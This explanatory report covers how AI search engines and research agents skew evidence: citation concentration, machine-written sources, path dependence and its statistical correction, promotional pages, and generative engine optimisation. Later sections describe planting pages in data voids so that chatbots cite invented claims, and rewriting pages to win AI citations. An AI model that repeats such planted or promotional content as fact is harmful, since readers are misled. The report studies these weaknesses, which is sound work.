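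They built a simpler system, Opinion-Aware RAG (O-RAG), which changes the text being searched but not the search method. A language model first lists things that people have opinions about, such as fees or moderators. It then reads each post and labels every opinion in it with the sentiment, its strength, the emotions involved and the kind of evidence offered, along with details of the author. The system splits each post by opinion, so a post that praises the moderators and complains about the fees becomes two entries, each with its own labels.

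The researchers compared O-RAG with an ordinary index of the same texts, using six months of posts from forums for online sellers and 6,256 reviews of three hotels. With 20 documents retrieved per question, O-RAG's distance from the corpus's distribution of sentiment was 18% smaller than the ordinary index's on the forums and 24%, 40% and 48% smaller on the hotels. Five colleagues also compared the two systems' answers to 48 forum questions without knowing which system had produced each answer, and preferred O-RAG's 79.2% of the time.

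The reduction in distance is the stronger result, although Agrawal et al. chose topics on which opinion was mixed and note that this may make the method look better than it is. The preference figure is weaker evidence about proportions. The colleagues who compared the answers had to choose the one that better reflected "a diverse and holistic range of opinions", so they could have preferred an answer that made a nine-to-one split sound even.

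O-RAG also covered some groups of authors less well. The share of business-size bands that appeared in the results fell from 78.3% to 68.1%, and the share of experience bands from 81.2% to 75.6%. Agrawal and colleagues found that much of the ordinary index's breadth came from irrelevant posts, and that among relevant posts O-RAG covered more groups. This is a fair defence, but only 35.4% of the documents O-RAG retrieved mentioned the subject (24.8% for the ordinary index), so there weren't many relevant posts to compare.

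The larger problem is that the corpus may not represent the population. O-RAG treats it as a sample of that population, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that this fails if the corpus is skewed. Sellers with a grievance probably post more than contented ones, so matching a forum perfectly may exaggerate the discontent. On the open web, the gap can be very large. The four-to-one selection was only 0.1 away from the 20 Verdacide pages, but 0.71 away from the nine separate sources behind them.

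*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a benchmark can measure coverage only against the viewpoints collected for it, and that its designers should state which population they mean. Fair ranking doesn't solve this problem either. *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics* (2020) defines a ranking as fair when a page's viewpoint doesn't affect its position. Such a ranking of the Verdacide pages would still, on average, give seven places in ten to supporters.

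### Choosing by question

Due weight suits factual topics. An article on whether Verdacide kills dandelions permanently should rely on the trial report, however many shops contradict it. Giving each side equal space, or requiring a statement from each, would treat the shops as more reliable than they are.

Equal space works better when a dispute is about values and each side has substantial support. Whether a town should ban weedkillers from private gardens depends partly on how much people care about tidy lawns, property rights and insects, and no experiment can settle that. Factual questions within the dispute, such as what the weedkillers do to bees, still call for due weight. A single article will therefore often need more than one standard of balance, and choosing between them is hardest when people disagree about whether a question is factual.

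For a consumer topic, it makes sense to represent opinions in proportion to how common they are among people who have used the product. If seven in ten customers would buy Verdacide again, the article should leave readers with roughly that impression, and should rely on independent tests for claims about performance. The proportion should be based on customers rather than pages, so the 12 copies of the press release should not affect it, since none of them reports a customer's results.

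## How searching favours dominant sites and early findings

A balanced article needs balanced evidence, and the search determines what evidence the model sees. Concentration, where a few sites supply a large share of the pages, can skew that evidence. So can path dependence in agents that search in several rounds, because the pages an agent reads early influence what it searches for next, which documents it chooses and when it stops.

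### What gives a site an advantage

Big sites have something on almost every subject, so they turn up for many different queries. Having the same owner as the search engine also seems to help a site. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 11,500 queries on Google in December 2025 and compared its ordinary results with its AI Overviews and its Gemini model. In general, the Overviews and Gemini cited popular sites less often than ordinary search did, but they cited YouTube, which Google owns, more often. The pattern is similar in China, where Baidu's assistant Wenxin takes 20.0% of its citations from Baijiahao, Baidu's publishing platform, and ByteDance's Doubao takes 13.6% from ByteDance's Toutiao, according to *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026).

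Websites can also stop Google from using their pages in Gemini's answers. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that had done this, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*. AI Overviews were also less likely to cite sites with the block, even though the block doesn't apply to AI Overviews. An article may therefore lack a reputable source because of a business decision unrelated to the article's topic.

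Long pages probably have an advantage too. The system selects individual passages rather than whole pages, so a page with forty passages has many more chances to be included than a page with two. If the manufacturer of Verdacide, the imaginary weedkiller, publishes a huge list of questions and answers, and a university publishes a short notice, most of the selected passages could come from the manufacturer. A limit on passages per page would prevent this. The effect follows from the selection method, but the audits described here didn't measure it, so its size is unknown.

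*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) describes an earlier audit in which researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election in several languages. In every language, Copilot relied heavily on English-language sources from Britain and the United States. Readers in Taiwan might reasonably expect more Taiwanese sources, though the British and American ones may be good.

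### How concentrated the citations are

Most audits measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For citations it is:

*G* = (1 / (2*U*²*x̄*)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|

*U* is the number of sites that received at least one citation, *x*ᵢ is the number of citations to site *i*, and *x̄* is the average per site. The double sum adds up the differences in citations between every pair of sites. *G* is 0 when every site receives the same number of citations, and it approaches 1 when one site out of very many receives almost all of them. If four sites receive 7, 1, 1 and 1 citations, *G* is 0.45.

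Yang analysed about 366,000 citations from people's conversations with 12 search models between March and May 2025. Only 9% of the citations went to news sites, and these were concentrated in a few outlets. Twenty outlets supplied 67.3% of the news citations in answers by OpenAI's models, and Reuters alone supplied 22.8%. The top twenty supplied 31.9% for Google's models and 28.5% for Perplexity's.

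Perplexity's citations were, however, more concentrated than Google's by the Gini coefficient (0.77 versus 0.69). This is because Perplexity cited 1,430 outlets, many only once or twice, while Google cited 881. A long list of rarely cited sites raises the coefficient even if no single site dominates. The top few sites' share of citations is usually a more useful measure of source bias.

The coefficient also depends on the questions asked. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) gives figures for product queries, and *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) gives figures for 712 queries about politics, health and the environment. The table compares them with Yang's figures for news.

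| Provider | News | Products | Politics, health, environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Google (Gemini) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

OpenAI has the highest figure in two columns and Google in the third, so it would be a mistake to call any one provider the most concentrated. (The studies also used different numbers of queries and different versions of the products, so small differences between columns mean little.)

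Citations concentrated on a few outlets can also lean politically. Yang classed outlets as left-leaning or right-leaning according to whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared them on Twitter. Left-leaning outlets received between 14.5% and 26.3% of the news citations, depending on the provider, and right-leaning ones received at most 1.2%. Most of the rest went to outlets in the centre. This measure is based on an outlet's audience, not on what a particular article argues, and it can't be used to determine the right share. An editor who applies due weight might accept a large imbalance if the outlets on one side were less reliable. Still, an article that relies on these citations is unlikely to present conservative arguments as conservatives make them.

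Generative search is not necessarily more concentrated on a few sites than conventional search. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries through Google in March and April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced an AI Overview. The five most frequent sites supplied 20.0% of the Overviews' citations but 47.0% of the links on the accompanying first pages of results. Much of this difference is due to social media platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, which supplied about half of the first-page links but only 14.2% of the citations. Half of the queries were about sport, so the pattern may differ for questions that people want long articles about.

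The Overviews also include many sites that a person would not normally see in search results. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, compared five generative engines with ordinary Google search on 4,706 queries. On average, 53% of the sites in an AI Overview were missing from the top ten ordinary results, and 27% were missing from the top hundred. Xu and colleagues, using different queries, found that 52% were missing from the top ten. Someone who checks an Overview for bias by looking at the ordinary results will therefore see a substantially different set of sites.

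Drawing on different sites didn't make the content more varied, though. Kirsten and colleagues used a language model to list the concepts that came up for each query, then counted how many appeared in each engine's results. Ordinary search covered 78% of them on average, and the generative engines covered between 71% and 78%. The first five ordinary results were usually enough for high coverage. Counting concepts doesn't directly measure the balance of viewpoints.

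Baidu's sources were the most concentrated in these audits. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.895 for Baidu's answers in Chinese, with 27.1% of the sources coming from a single site. Google's coefficient was 0.500 in Chinese and 0.462 in English. The Chinese-language web alone can't explain Baidu's figure, because Google spread its citations almost as widely in Chinese as in English.

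### Subjects with little written about them

The web has too little material on some subjects for a search engine to choose from. Fan and Gardent studied this problem in *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies* (2022), before ChatGPT was released. Their system searched an archive of the web for a person's name and occupation, retrieved up to twenty pages, picked out relevant sentences and wrote a biography one section at a time. They tested it on 1,527 women with Wikipedia articles and on a general sample of biographies.

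The pages the search found for the women had 24.9% of their words in common with the Wikipedia article, compared with 39.8% for the general sample. The generated biographies of women also scored lower on ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. Biographies of women in Asia scored 18.4 and those of women in Africa 17.3, compared with 21.8 for the general sample.

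Better retrieval helped least for subjects with the least evidence online, because a system gains little by choosing well among pages that hardly mention them. The simplest version of Fan and Gardent's system read the search results from the top until its input was full. Adding a component that selected the most relevant sentences raised the score by 2.4 points for biographies in general but by only 0.7 for those of women in Africa.

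The general sample includes both women and men, so the comparison isn't strictly between the two, and the women's articles were shorter. But Fan and Gardent chose women whose articles had earned one of Wikipedia's quality ratings, which means human editors had found enough to write about. The gap may be larger for women without such articles. Fan and Gardent mention Donna Strickland, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had no Wikipedia article because there was too little about her on the web to base one on.

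The language model in that study is long obsolete, but a better model would still have too few pages to read. A shortage of pages also makes it easier for one source to dominate. If the search finds three pages about a scientist and the longest is a profile by her employer, the article will probably describe her much as her employer does.

### Machine-written pages as sources

Language models can fill gaps in web coverage by producing more pages, which other models may then cite. Those pages may also have an advantage unrelated to their content, because some retrievers rank machine-written text higher. Dai and colleagues reported this bias in 2024 for neural retrievers, which compare texts by meaning rather than by matching words.

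Researchers disagree about why retrievers favour machine-written text. Huang and colleagues list several explanations from earlier work. Many retrievers are designed like language models, so they may respond well to text that such models produce. Retrievers may also favour text with low perplexity, which a language model can easily predict. Huang and colleagues themselves attribute the bias to the examples used to train retrievers to recognise relevant text. If the relevant passages in those examples happen to be tidier than the irrelevant ones, the retriever can learn to favour tidy text, and machine-written text is usually tidy.

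If training is the cause, as *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* also concludes, a retriever trained differently might have no preference, or even favour human writing. These tests also compare passages in a laboratory, whereas a web search engine ranks pages by many other things too, such as a site's reputation.

Generative search engines cite a fair number of machine-written pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos collected the pages that four engines cited and ran the text of 19,154 of them through Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text. It flagged about 16% overall, with rates of 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The true rates may be higher, because Pangram flagged none of 200 texts by humans but missed about 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing machine-written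 material.

These percentages don't show that the engines prefer machine-written pages, because we don't know what share of the pages available on each question were machine-written. If that share is also 16%, the engines have no preference.

In the audit, the 25 most-cited sites supplied 23.8% of all citations but only 2.9% of the machine-written pages. Almost all the other machine-written pages came from sites that the engines cited rarely. Relying less on dominant sites therefore has a drawback, because some of the obscure sites that replace them publish text from another language model.

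Once a generated article is online, it can become a source for the next one. Suppose a model writes a calm, well-cited article from the 12 copies of the press release about Verdacide, and a second system treats that article as a thirteenth source. The article looks more trustworthy than the shops' pages because it has footnotes and no advertising language, but it contains no new evidence, and its claims are harder to trace to the manufacturer.

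There are signs that bias has begun to pass from one generated article to another. When Grossman and colleagues asked what members of Congress and their defeated opponents were known for, Gemini cited the machine-written Grokipedia, which tends to flatter politicians, more often than ordinary search did. But none of these studies traced a particular claim from one generated article to another, so how much bias builds up this way is unknown.

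Xu and colleagues worry about a slower feedback loop, caused by lost advertising income. About half of the pages that AI Overviews cite carry advertising, and a field experiment that they quote found that the Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Publishers who lose that income may do less original reporting, and later articles would then have to rely on weaker sources. Xu and colleagues didn't test this prediction.

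### How early findings steer a search

The wording of the first query has a large influence on which sources a model finds. Grossman and colleagues made trivial changes to 200 queries, such as replacing "what is" with "what's" or adding a question mark. They compared the lists of sources using a score from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical lists) that gives more weight to the top places. For AI Overviews, two runs of an identical query scored 0.69, compared with 0.49 after a trivial change. The more the sources differed, the more the text of the Overview tended to differ.

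A chance result early on can affect a deep research agent more than a generative search engine that searches only once, because the agent bases later searches on what it has already found. If the first page it opens supports a claim, the agent may search for more about that evidence, open more pages that agree, and stop before it finds any that don't.

An agent's interpretation of the question can have the same effect. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, had two agents each compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses 18 times. Some instructions asked for special attention to long-term resilience without saying how to judge it. In four of six such runs, the agent built on Anthropic's model searched for credit ratings, cited them and used them to compare the companies. Credit ratings are sensible to consider, but the agent chose them, and that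 choice influenced both the evidence and the argument. Sharma and Suchdev also mention another study, in which research agents favoured evidence they had met early or repeatedly.

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough measurement of path dependence. The researchers gave the public agent Open Deep Research a fixed collection of documents for and against various claims. They ran each search twice from the same starting point and with the same first query, once with the search tool favouring supporting documents and once with it favouring opposing ones. By the fourth round, the two versions had issued different queries in 63.9% of cases and had chosen a different sequence of documents in 75.0%. The researchers had made the model give identical responses to identical inputs, so the queries can only have diverged because the agent had read different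 documents.

### Estimating what the unread documents say

Xiao and colleagues asked whether an auditor could correct for this afterwards. In their study, the candidate pool is a fixed set of documents on one question. Each document has a score from −1 (entirely against the claim) to +1 (entirely for it), and the target is the average score of the whole pool.

For example, a pool of ten documents might contain six that support a claim and four that oppose it. Scoring each supporting document +1 and each opposing one −1 gives an average of (6 − 4) / 10 = +0.2, which slightly favours the claim. If an agent reads three of the supporting documents and one opposing document, the average for those four is (3 − 1) / 4 = +0.5. Its report may describe all four accurately and still make the case for the claim look much stronger than it is.

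The correction method, Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), relies on the fact that some documents were more likely to be picks than others. It works in two steps, beginning with a raw estimate:

raw estimate = *m̄* + (1/*K*) × Σₜ (*Y*ₜ − *m*ₜ) / (*N* × *p*ₜ × *s*ₜ)

Before the search begins, a separate model predicts the score of every document in the pool, and *m̄* is the average of those predictions. *Y*ₜ is the actual score of the document that the agent reads in round *t*, and *m*ₜ is its predicted score, so the top of the fraction is the error in the prediction. *N* is the number of documents in the pool and *K* is the maximum number of rounds. *p*ₜ is the probability that the agent would pick that document in that round, and *s*ₜ is the probability that the search would reach that round. Dividing by these probabilities gives more weight to documents that the agent was unlikely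 to reach.

In the example, suppose that the predictions are all zero, so *m̄* is zero, and that the agent always reads four documents, so *s*ₜ is 1. In each round, the agent has a 1 in 8 chance of picking any given supporting document and a 1 in 16 chance of picking any given opposing one. These chances stay the same throughout, and the agent may pick the same document again. Each supporting document it picks contributes 1 / (10 × 1/8) = +0.8, and each opposing document contributes −1 / (10 × 1/16) = −1.6. Opposing documents get twice the weight because they are half as likely to be picked. If the agent picks three supporting documents and one opposing one, their average contribution is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.6) / 4 = +0.2, which is exactly the average of the pool.

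Stopping works the same way. If the search had only a 50% chance of reaching the third round, *s*ₜ would be 0.5, and documents from that round would count double to make up for the searches that ended earlier.

The exact answer in the example was partly luck. The raw estimate is right on average over many searches, but a single search of four documents can be far off. The second step therefore pulls the raw estimate back towards the prediction:

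CESS estimate = *m̄* + *λ* × (raw estimate − *m̄*)

The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction to keep, and the method cuts off any result beyond −1 or +1. Here are the three likeliest outcomes in the example, with *λ* at 0.5 and a true average of +0.2:

| Documents read | Their average | Raw estimate | CESS estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| 3 for, 1 against | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
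| 2 for, 2 against | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

CESS is closer than the raw estimate in the first and last rows and slightly further away in the middle one. In the last row, a simple average of the documents would have been better than either.

### How well the correction works

Xiao and colleagues tested CESS on 200 questions from medical systematic reviews, which gather the studies on a question. The pools contained 3,169 studies. Two language models each searched for four rounds, with the studies in three different orders. A study's score shows whether it found an increase or a decrease in the outcome, so a study that found a treatment increased deaths would have a positive score.

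They also tested it on 216 runs of Open Deep Research, using 36 debatable claims, two document orders and three repeats. They changed only the agent's search tool, and the main analysis covers the first two documents the agent picked in each run.

The table gives the average error against the pool's true average. It also gives the ranking sensitivity, which is how much an estimate changes when the same documents appear with supporters first instead of opponents first. Lower is better for both.

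| Estimate | Error, reviews | Sensitivity, reviews | Error, public agent | Sensitivity, public agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Prediction alone | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Raw estimate | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

Compared with averaging the documents read, CESS reduced the error by 9.2% on the reviews and by 60.1% with the public agent. It reduced ranking sensitivity by 39.4% on the reviews and by 87.2% with the public agent. With the public agent, changing only the order of the documents moved the average of the documents it read by 0.585 on a scale two units long.

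Most of the 60.1% reduction in error came from having a model predict the stance of every document in the pool. That prediction alone, which ignores everything the agent read, reduced the error by 58%. On the reviews, the prediction was poor and CESS added more, but the raw estimate was slightly worse than no correction. Weighting by probability needs more than four documents to work well by itself.

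In a further test with up to ten rounds, Xiao and colleagues found that a cruder method had a lower error than CESS (0.243 against 0.310). This method moved the average of the documents read three-quarters of the way towards the average on a separate set of questions. CESS also put the evidence on the wrong side, or wrongly called it neutral, in 52% of cases, compared with 42% for the uncorrected average. Their results suggest that CESS is a promising audit method but isn't yet dependable enough for judging which way the evidence on a single question points.

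### Why a corrected estimate doesn't reveal the effect of a search

CESS can't be used to compare two ways of searching. Suppose an agent searches the ten documents twice. If the supporting documents come first, it reads three for and one against, and their average is +0.5. If the opposing documents come first, it reads one for and three against, and the average falls by a whole point, to −0.5.

If the chances of picking each side are three in four and one in four in the first search, and the other way round in the second, the raw estimate is +0.2 both times, and the difference between the corrected figures is zero. Anyone who took this zero as the effect of the order would conclude that the order made no difference, when it reversed what the agent saw. Xiao and colleagues prove that any method that recovers the pool's average under every way of searching must, on average, give the same answer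 for all of them, so it removes the difference one wants to measure.

To test what effects the way of searching has, Xiao and colleagues varied it in 4,800 further runs on review questions. Documents were selected either by the agent or at random, and the search ran either until the agent decided to stop or for a fixed ten rounds. Agents that could decide stopped after about five rounds on average.

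The effect of letting the agent pick documents was fairly consistent for each question across three repeats, scoring about 0.68 where 1 is perfect agreement, but the effect of letting it decide when to stop was not, scoring about 0.10. A few repeated runs on a question could therefore tell an auditor something about how an agent picks documents, but many more would be needed to learn about when it stops. Differences between CESS estimates were only weakly related to the measured effects of picking, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.24 for the two models.

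### From a fixed pool to the web

The pool's average can differ from the truth about a question. CESS gives each document the same weight by default, so 12 copies of a press release count 12 times, although an auditor can choose other weights in advance. Someone also has to assemble the pool before the search begins. If they use a search engine, any concentration in its results will carry over to the pool, and CESS will accurately recover a skewed average.

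The method also needs a record of how likely the agent was to pick each document. Xiao and colleagues had one because they built the search tool. An outsider auditing a commercial agent would normally have only the finished report and its citations.

Weighting cannot correct for documents that the agent could never have reached, so Xiao and colleagues then give a range for the pool's average instead of a single figure. If two of the four opposing documents in the example were out of reach, the other eight would average +0.5. The missing two could both be fully against the claim or fully for it, so the average for all ten could be anywhere from +0.2 to +0.6. That range is already 0.4 wide with only a fifth of the documents missing, and on the open web nobody knows what fraction is missing.

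## How promotional and covertly partisan pages enter the evidence

Some pages in search results exist to sell a product or help a candidate win an election, and many of their publishers don't disclose this. The publishers rarely need to trick the search engine, because such a page is often the closest match to the query, and on an obscure subject it may be the only one.

### Why these pages rank and get quoted

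Companies have good reason to answer the exact questions customers ask. Someone searching for the best weedkiller for clover in a small lawn may well find a page with nearly that title, probably written by someone at a firm that sells weedkiller. A university's gardening service has no reason to write a separate page for every such question.

Overthink Group, a commercial publisher, describes spam sites that carry an article for every software phrase someone might type into ChatGPT. Established directories such as Gartner don't do this, because Google penalises redundant pages. ChatGPT therefore tends to find a closer match for a given phrase on the spam sites.

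ChatGPT's queries may add to the problem. In Minuttia × Convex Works' *Self-Promotional Content Data Study* of 18,084 questions about software, 71% of ChatGPT's searches named exactly one product. When ChatGPT limited a search to a single website, that site was a vendor's own in 92% of cases.

Sellers and campaigns have budgets for publishing, so they publish a great deal. Their pages also suit a system that selects passages. A product page usually puts each answer in a short paragraph under its own heading, so the paragraph still makes sense when extracted. In a trial report, a success rate after six weeks and a warning about the following spring may be several pages apart, so the system may extract the first without the second.

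A page needs none of these advantages to enter the evidence if nobody else has written about its subject. Gadget Review's *Google’s AI is Being Manipulated While Company Scrambles* reports that a journalist falsely claimed in one blog post to be a world champion at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, Google's AI search features were repeating the claim as fact.

### Writing pages for AI systems to cite

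Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing or rewriting web pages so that AI systems cite them more. It resembles search engine optimisation, but it aims to make a page supply more of the answer and appear earlier in it, rather than move up a list of links. The practice isn't dishonest in itself. A university could use it to get a herbicide trial noticed, though a manufacturer is more likely to pay for it.

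Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) automated the process in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*. For each question, their program picks the two documents that differ most in how prominent they are in the answer, and a language model explains why one was more prominent. The program turns these explanations into general rules, such as covering a topic comprehensively, and a model then rewrites a page to follow them.

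The researchers tested this on simulated search engines that answered each question from five documents. When Gemini answered research questions, a document's share of the answer text rose from 20.11% before rewriting, about an equal share, to 42.87% after.

Wu and colleagues call their method cooperative because the answers generally stayed about as good as before. In one exception, when Claude wrote the answers to research questions, a measure of faithfulness fell from 96.51% to 84.98%. But they didn't measure balance. If one document's share rises from 20% to 43%, the combined share of the other four falls from 80% to 57%. If that document is a manufacturer's, the answer will lean further towards the manufacturer.

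The test also gave the model the five documents directly, so it can't show whether rewriting helps a page get retrieved. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) sampled 282 difficult research questions for which people had already listed relevant pages, and recorded which pages ChatGPT retrieved and which of those it cited. A language model labelled the pages for 15 features, and the researchers estimated how each feature was related to the outcome with the others held constant.

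Some of the results in the table are odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means that pages with the feature had twice the odds of pages without it, and a ratio below 1 means that they had lower odds.

| Feature of the page | Retrieval | Citation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate technical terms | 2.26 | 1.71 |
| Statistics | 2.11 | 1.17 |
| Citations in the text | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| Early summary | no clear effect | 1.32 |
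| Clear information about the author or publisher | 0.88 | no clear effect |
| Plain-language explanations | no clear effect | 0.53 |
| Fluent prose | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Unnatural repetition of keywords | 0.37 | no clear effect |

Crude spam did badly, while pages that looked like evidence did well. A manufacturer can easily make its page look like evidence by including a statistic, such as "nine dandelions in ten within six weeks", and a citation, such as a link to the trial report. More worryingly, pages that identified their author or publisher had slightly lower odds of retrieval, even though readers need that information to recognise a promotional page.

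These are correlations, so adding a feature to a page may not have the same effect. Fluent prose, for instance, may be typical of essays, which seldom contain the obscure facts needed to answer these questions. When Wu and colleagues rewrote pages to be more fluent, the pages' share of the answers to research questions rose from 20.11% to 27.54%.

### Subjects with only one page

A data void is a search phrase for which the web has little or no content, so whoever first publishes pages that match it supplies most of what a search can find. The term comes from research on ordinary search engines, where a user can see that the results are few and odd. A generated answer hides this because it reads much the same whether the model found one page or fifty.

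Guerra and colleagues tested how easily such a page gets into an answer. They invented 56 harmless topics, such as a claim that green jackets at a summit in New Delhi were coordinated political branding, and published one page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, nearly always as a cited source, and all nine answers about the green jackets cited it.

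None of the 15 topics whose pages were on the least visible websites appeared in any answer. Among the other 41 topics, the success rate was 42.3%, but it varied widely. An invented name for the rules on health-data privacy came up in only one of nine answers, even though its page was on a well-established site, perhaps because the models found better material about the real rules. Claims tied to recent events were the most likely to succeed, and questions that presupposed a conspiracy were the least likely.

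Pages with GEO features such as statistics and an early summary did no better than pages without them. Only ten pages lacked the features, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect, though they could rule out a doubling of the odds. The result makes sense if the features help a page beat its competitors, because a page in a data void has almost no competitors.

Sceptical questions made no clear difference to whether the page appeared, though they produced more warnings. Only 26.8% of the 149 answers that used or cited planted content expressed any doubt about it. ChatGPT expressed doubt in seven of 13 answers to sceptical questions, and Gemini in one of 18 answers to neutral ones.

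The researchers put the planted claim or phrase into every question and didn't test broad questions, such as which supplements are safe for children, so the 31% isn't the chance that a planted page will get into an ordinary article. Newer models have also replaced the ones they used.

A deep research agent can also end up in a data void through its own searches. Suppose the maker of Verdacide, an imaginary weedkiller, advertises its "RootLock action". An agent that reads this phrase on one page and then searches for it will find the maker's other pages and the shop pages that copied them. It may then report that several sources describe RootLock.

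### Signs of a promotional page

Promotional and covertly partisan pages come in several kinds, and each tends to give itself away differently.

| Kind of page | Example | Telltale sign |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own ranking | Verdacide's maker publishes "The ten best weedkillers" | The site's owner also makes the product in first place |
| Affiliate review | A gardening blog recommends Verdacide and earns a commission on each box sold through its links | A notice about commissions, often in small print |
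| Press release | A trade magazine prints the maker's announcement under its own headline | Identical sentences on other sites, and quotations only from the company |
| Company profile | A business directory calls the maker "a leader in lawn care" | Wording that matches the company's own "About us" page |
| Political site posing as local news | A new "local newspaper" covers one candidate and little else | No named owner, and hardly any ordinary local news |

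None of these signs is proof, since a small but genuine local paper may forget to name its owner and a careful reviewer may earn commissions. A model can also easily miss the signs, because they are seldom in the passage that answers the query. The commission notice may be at the top of the page, the owner's name may be on another page, and copied sentences can be found only by comparing several sites.

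### Vendors' lists and affiliate reviews

Minuttia and Convex Works put software questions to Google Search, AI Overviews, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity. Most were requests for alternatives to a product or for a comparison. Between 34% and 47% of the product lists that these services cited were self-promotional. Of those, 87% ranked the vendor's own product first, and only 16% clearly disclosed the vendor.

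The first range is a share of the cited lists, so the share of all cited pages is smaller. Questions about alternatives also invite lists, and an article on the history of accounting software would presumably cite fewer. The proportion varied from 12% to 76% between categories of software. Blocking the 20 most-cited vendors would achieve little, because they received only 6% of the citations. Minuttia has a commercial interest in the subject because it is a marketing agency for software companies, the kind of business that publishes these lists.

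For affiliate reviews, the best available figures come from GetCited, a Berlin agency that places comparison articles on media sites so that AI systems will recommend its clients. *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes the agency's method. In April 2026, GetCited's partner asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google 3,334 English questions about what to buy. GetCited then scanned the cited pages for affiliate notices, partner content and advertising labels. It found such disclosures on the pages behind 25.4% of 106,758 citations, and most of these pages were affiliate content.

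| Service | Citations with a disclosed commercial interest | Answers with at least one | Answers mostly based on such pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 31.1% | 89% | 17% |
| Google AI Overviews | 23.6% | 77% | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 22.5% | 91% | 5% |

ChatGPT had the lowest share of commercial citations but the highest share of answers with at least one, because it cited about twice as many pages per answer as the others. A longer list of sources can still include commercial pages, but they are less likely to supply most of the evidence.

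GetCited profits if companies believe that comparison articles influence AI systems, so it has a reason to want a high figure. The scan counted some pages by mistake, which could have raised the figure by a few points. It also missed pages that don't disclose their interest, and there could be many of these. Most of the vendors' lists in the software study had no clear disclosure, so a scan of this kind would probably treat them as independent.

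An affiliate review may be sound, and some publishers test products thoroughly before recommending them. Such reviews skew an article mainly by omitting what the publisher has no incentive to include. A review site earns nothing when a reader decides to mow a little higher instead of buying weedkiller, so an article that relies on these reviews will probably compare weedkillers carefully and hardly mention mowing.

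### Whose pages appear in answers about brands

Estimates of how much brands contribute to AI answers vary widely. Yext, a company that sells brand visibility, reports that 86% of citations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity lead to sources that brands control (Russell, *First-party websites, product listings dominate AI search citations*). In *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, Żatuchin (2026) found that 17.6% of 131,512 citations in answers about 66 brands led to websites associated with the brand.

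Much of the gap arises because Yext counts listings, such as entries in business directories, as brand-controlled, and these make up 42% of its citations. The brands' own websites account for another 44%, still well over twice Żatuchin's figure. Differences in the questions asked probably explain some of the remaining gap. Yext also benefits if companies think they can control what AI systems cite.

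Żatuchin's figure has its own weaknesses. A program assigned the categories, and nobody checked a sample by hand. The program initially found one brand website among Gemini's 23,032 citations, because Gemini's links pass through a Google address that hides the destination. After Żatuchin corrected for this, brand websites made up 6.4% of Gemini's citations, compared with 16.2% for OpenAI's models and 20.7% for Perplexity. Żatuchin also withdrew an earlier estimate of how many of the cited sites the brands owned, because the calculation couldn't be repeated.

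The 82.4% may also include sources that aren't independent, since it covers everything that the program didn't link to the brand. A shop that sells the product or an affiliate site that reviews it would count as outside. In a separate set of answers about Polish brands, four recruitment sites received 637 citations in total, and Polish Wikipedia received 297. Employers write much of what appears on recruitment sites, so a flattering company profile can reach an article through a site that the company doesn't own.

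Press releases are even harder to count. MediaPost describes a 2025 study by the company Xfunnel in which public-relations material received less than 2% of citations, but a count by type of page can miss releases that other sites have reprinted. The 12 copies of Verdacide's press release, for example, would probably be counted as shop and blog pages.

### Political sites posing as local news

Partisan groups have long set up websites that look like local newspapers. The Tow Center (2022), a journalism research centre, studied one such network, Metric Media, which had more than 1,200 sites and presented itself as filling the gap left by shrinking local papers. By 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had counted at least 1,265 American sites that either posed as local news for political purposes or had undisclosed political funding. The country had fewer daily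 local newspapers, 1,213, according to Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024).

Chatbots now cite partisan news sites. In an audit that NewsGuard's analysts published in *Politico* in September 2026, seven chatbots answered election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, but only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. The text of 7.7% of the answers named no source except a partisan site.

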